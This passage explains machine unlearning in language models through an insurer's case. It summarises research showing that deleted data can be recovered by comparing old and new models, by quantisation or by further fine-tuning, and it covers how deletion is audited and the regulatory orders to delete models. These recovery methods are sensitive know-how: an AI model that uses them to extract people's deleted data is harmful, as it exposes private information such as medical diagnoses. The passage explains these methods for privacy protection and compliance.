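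Even exact retraining can expose deleted data if somebody kept the old model. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), Wu, Pang and colleagues compared a model from before a deletion with one retrained without the deleted data. The differences between the models helped reveal that data, and in some tests doubled the success of extracting it. An insurer that retrains should therefore also destroy the old adapter and its checkpoints, including those in backups.

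### Approximate unlearning and data that came back

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights instead of starting again. A common approach trains the model to minimise

loss on the data to keep − λ × loss on the data to forget

The minus sign pushes the model to predict the unwanted text badly, and λ sets how strongly. The remaining term is meant to stop the model from forgetting everything else. This method needs much less computation than retraining a large model, but it can hide information without removing it.

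*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that quantisation, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can restore knowledge the model was supposed to forget. Unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes. If a weight moves from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed version keeps only tenths, both values become 0.5. Before compression, models treated with such methods retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After four-bit compression, which leaves only 16 possible values for each weight, they retained 83 percent. An insurer could therefore test and approve an unlearned model in its data centre, then bring Ms Keller's diagnosis back by compressing the model for its assessors' tablets.

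Further training can also restore information that a model has supposedly unlearned. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the unlearned facts. Accuracy on the other facts recovered to 88 percent of its level before unlearning, although those facts could not be guessed from the ones used for retraining. An attacker would need the weights and part of the deleted data, which a former employee with an old copy of the archive might have.

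In the *Sleeping Secrets* experiments, more fine-tuning brought back email addresses that the model had forgotten without being trained to, but it had hardly any effect when the researchers had explicitly trained the model to forget them. Unlearning can therefore make a particular attack much harder. It is a sensible stopgap until the insurer next retrains the model, but the evidence doesn't justify telling Ms Keller that her data is gone.

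### Checking that a provider has deleted everything

If an outside company holds the model, the insurer can't inspect all of that company's disks and backups. A canary test on the new model could show that the deletion failed, but passing the test would not prove that the deletion succeeded. No test of the new model can detect other copies of the old one.

Even full access to the new weights would not prove deletion. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that training with a record and training without it can lead to the same weights. Proof therefore has to come from the process, such as retraining logs that an outside auditor has checked. A contract can require this proof and a list of every place the provider kept the dataset, the checkpoints and the model. The insurer can also destroy any encryption key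 it controls.

Regulators have mostly avoided the problem by ordering companies to delete whole models. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in its 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. A year later WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data it had illegally collected from children. Under a 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete photos and the algorithms developed from them. None of these cases involved a language model, but an order like Rite Aid's would affect both an insurer and its training provider.

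The European Data Protection Board also says that regulators may order a company to erase a model if a lesser measure is not enough and the order is proportionate. The Munich court was more flexible towards OpenAI. It accepted that removing training data from a finished model is difficult but still made the company responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI might need output filters, licences or retraining to comply. Of these, only retraining would remove Ms Keller's diagnosis from the insurer's adapter.
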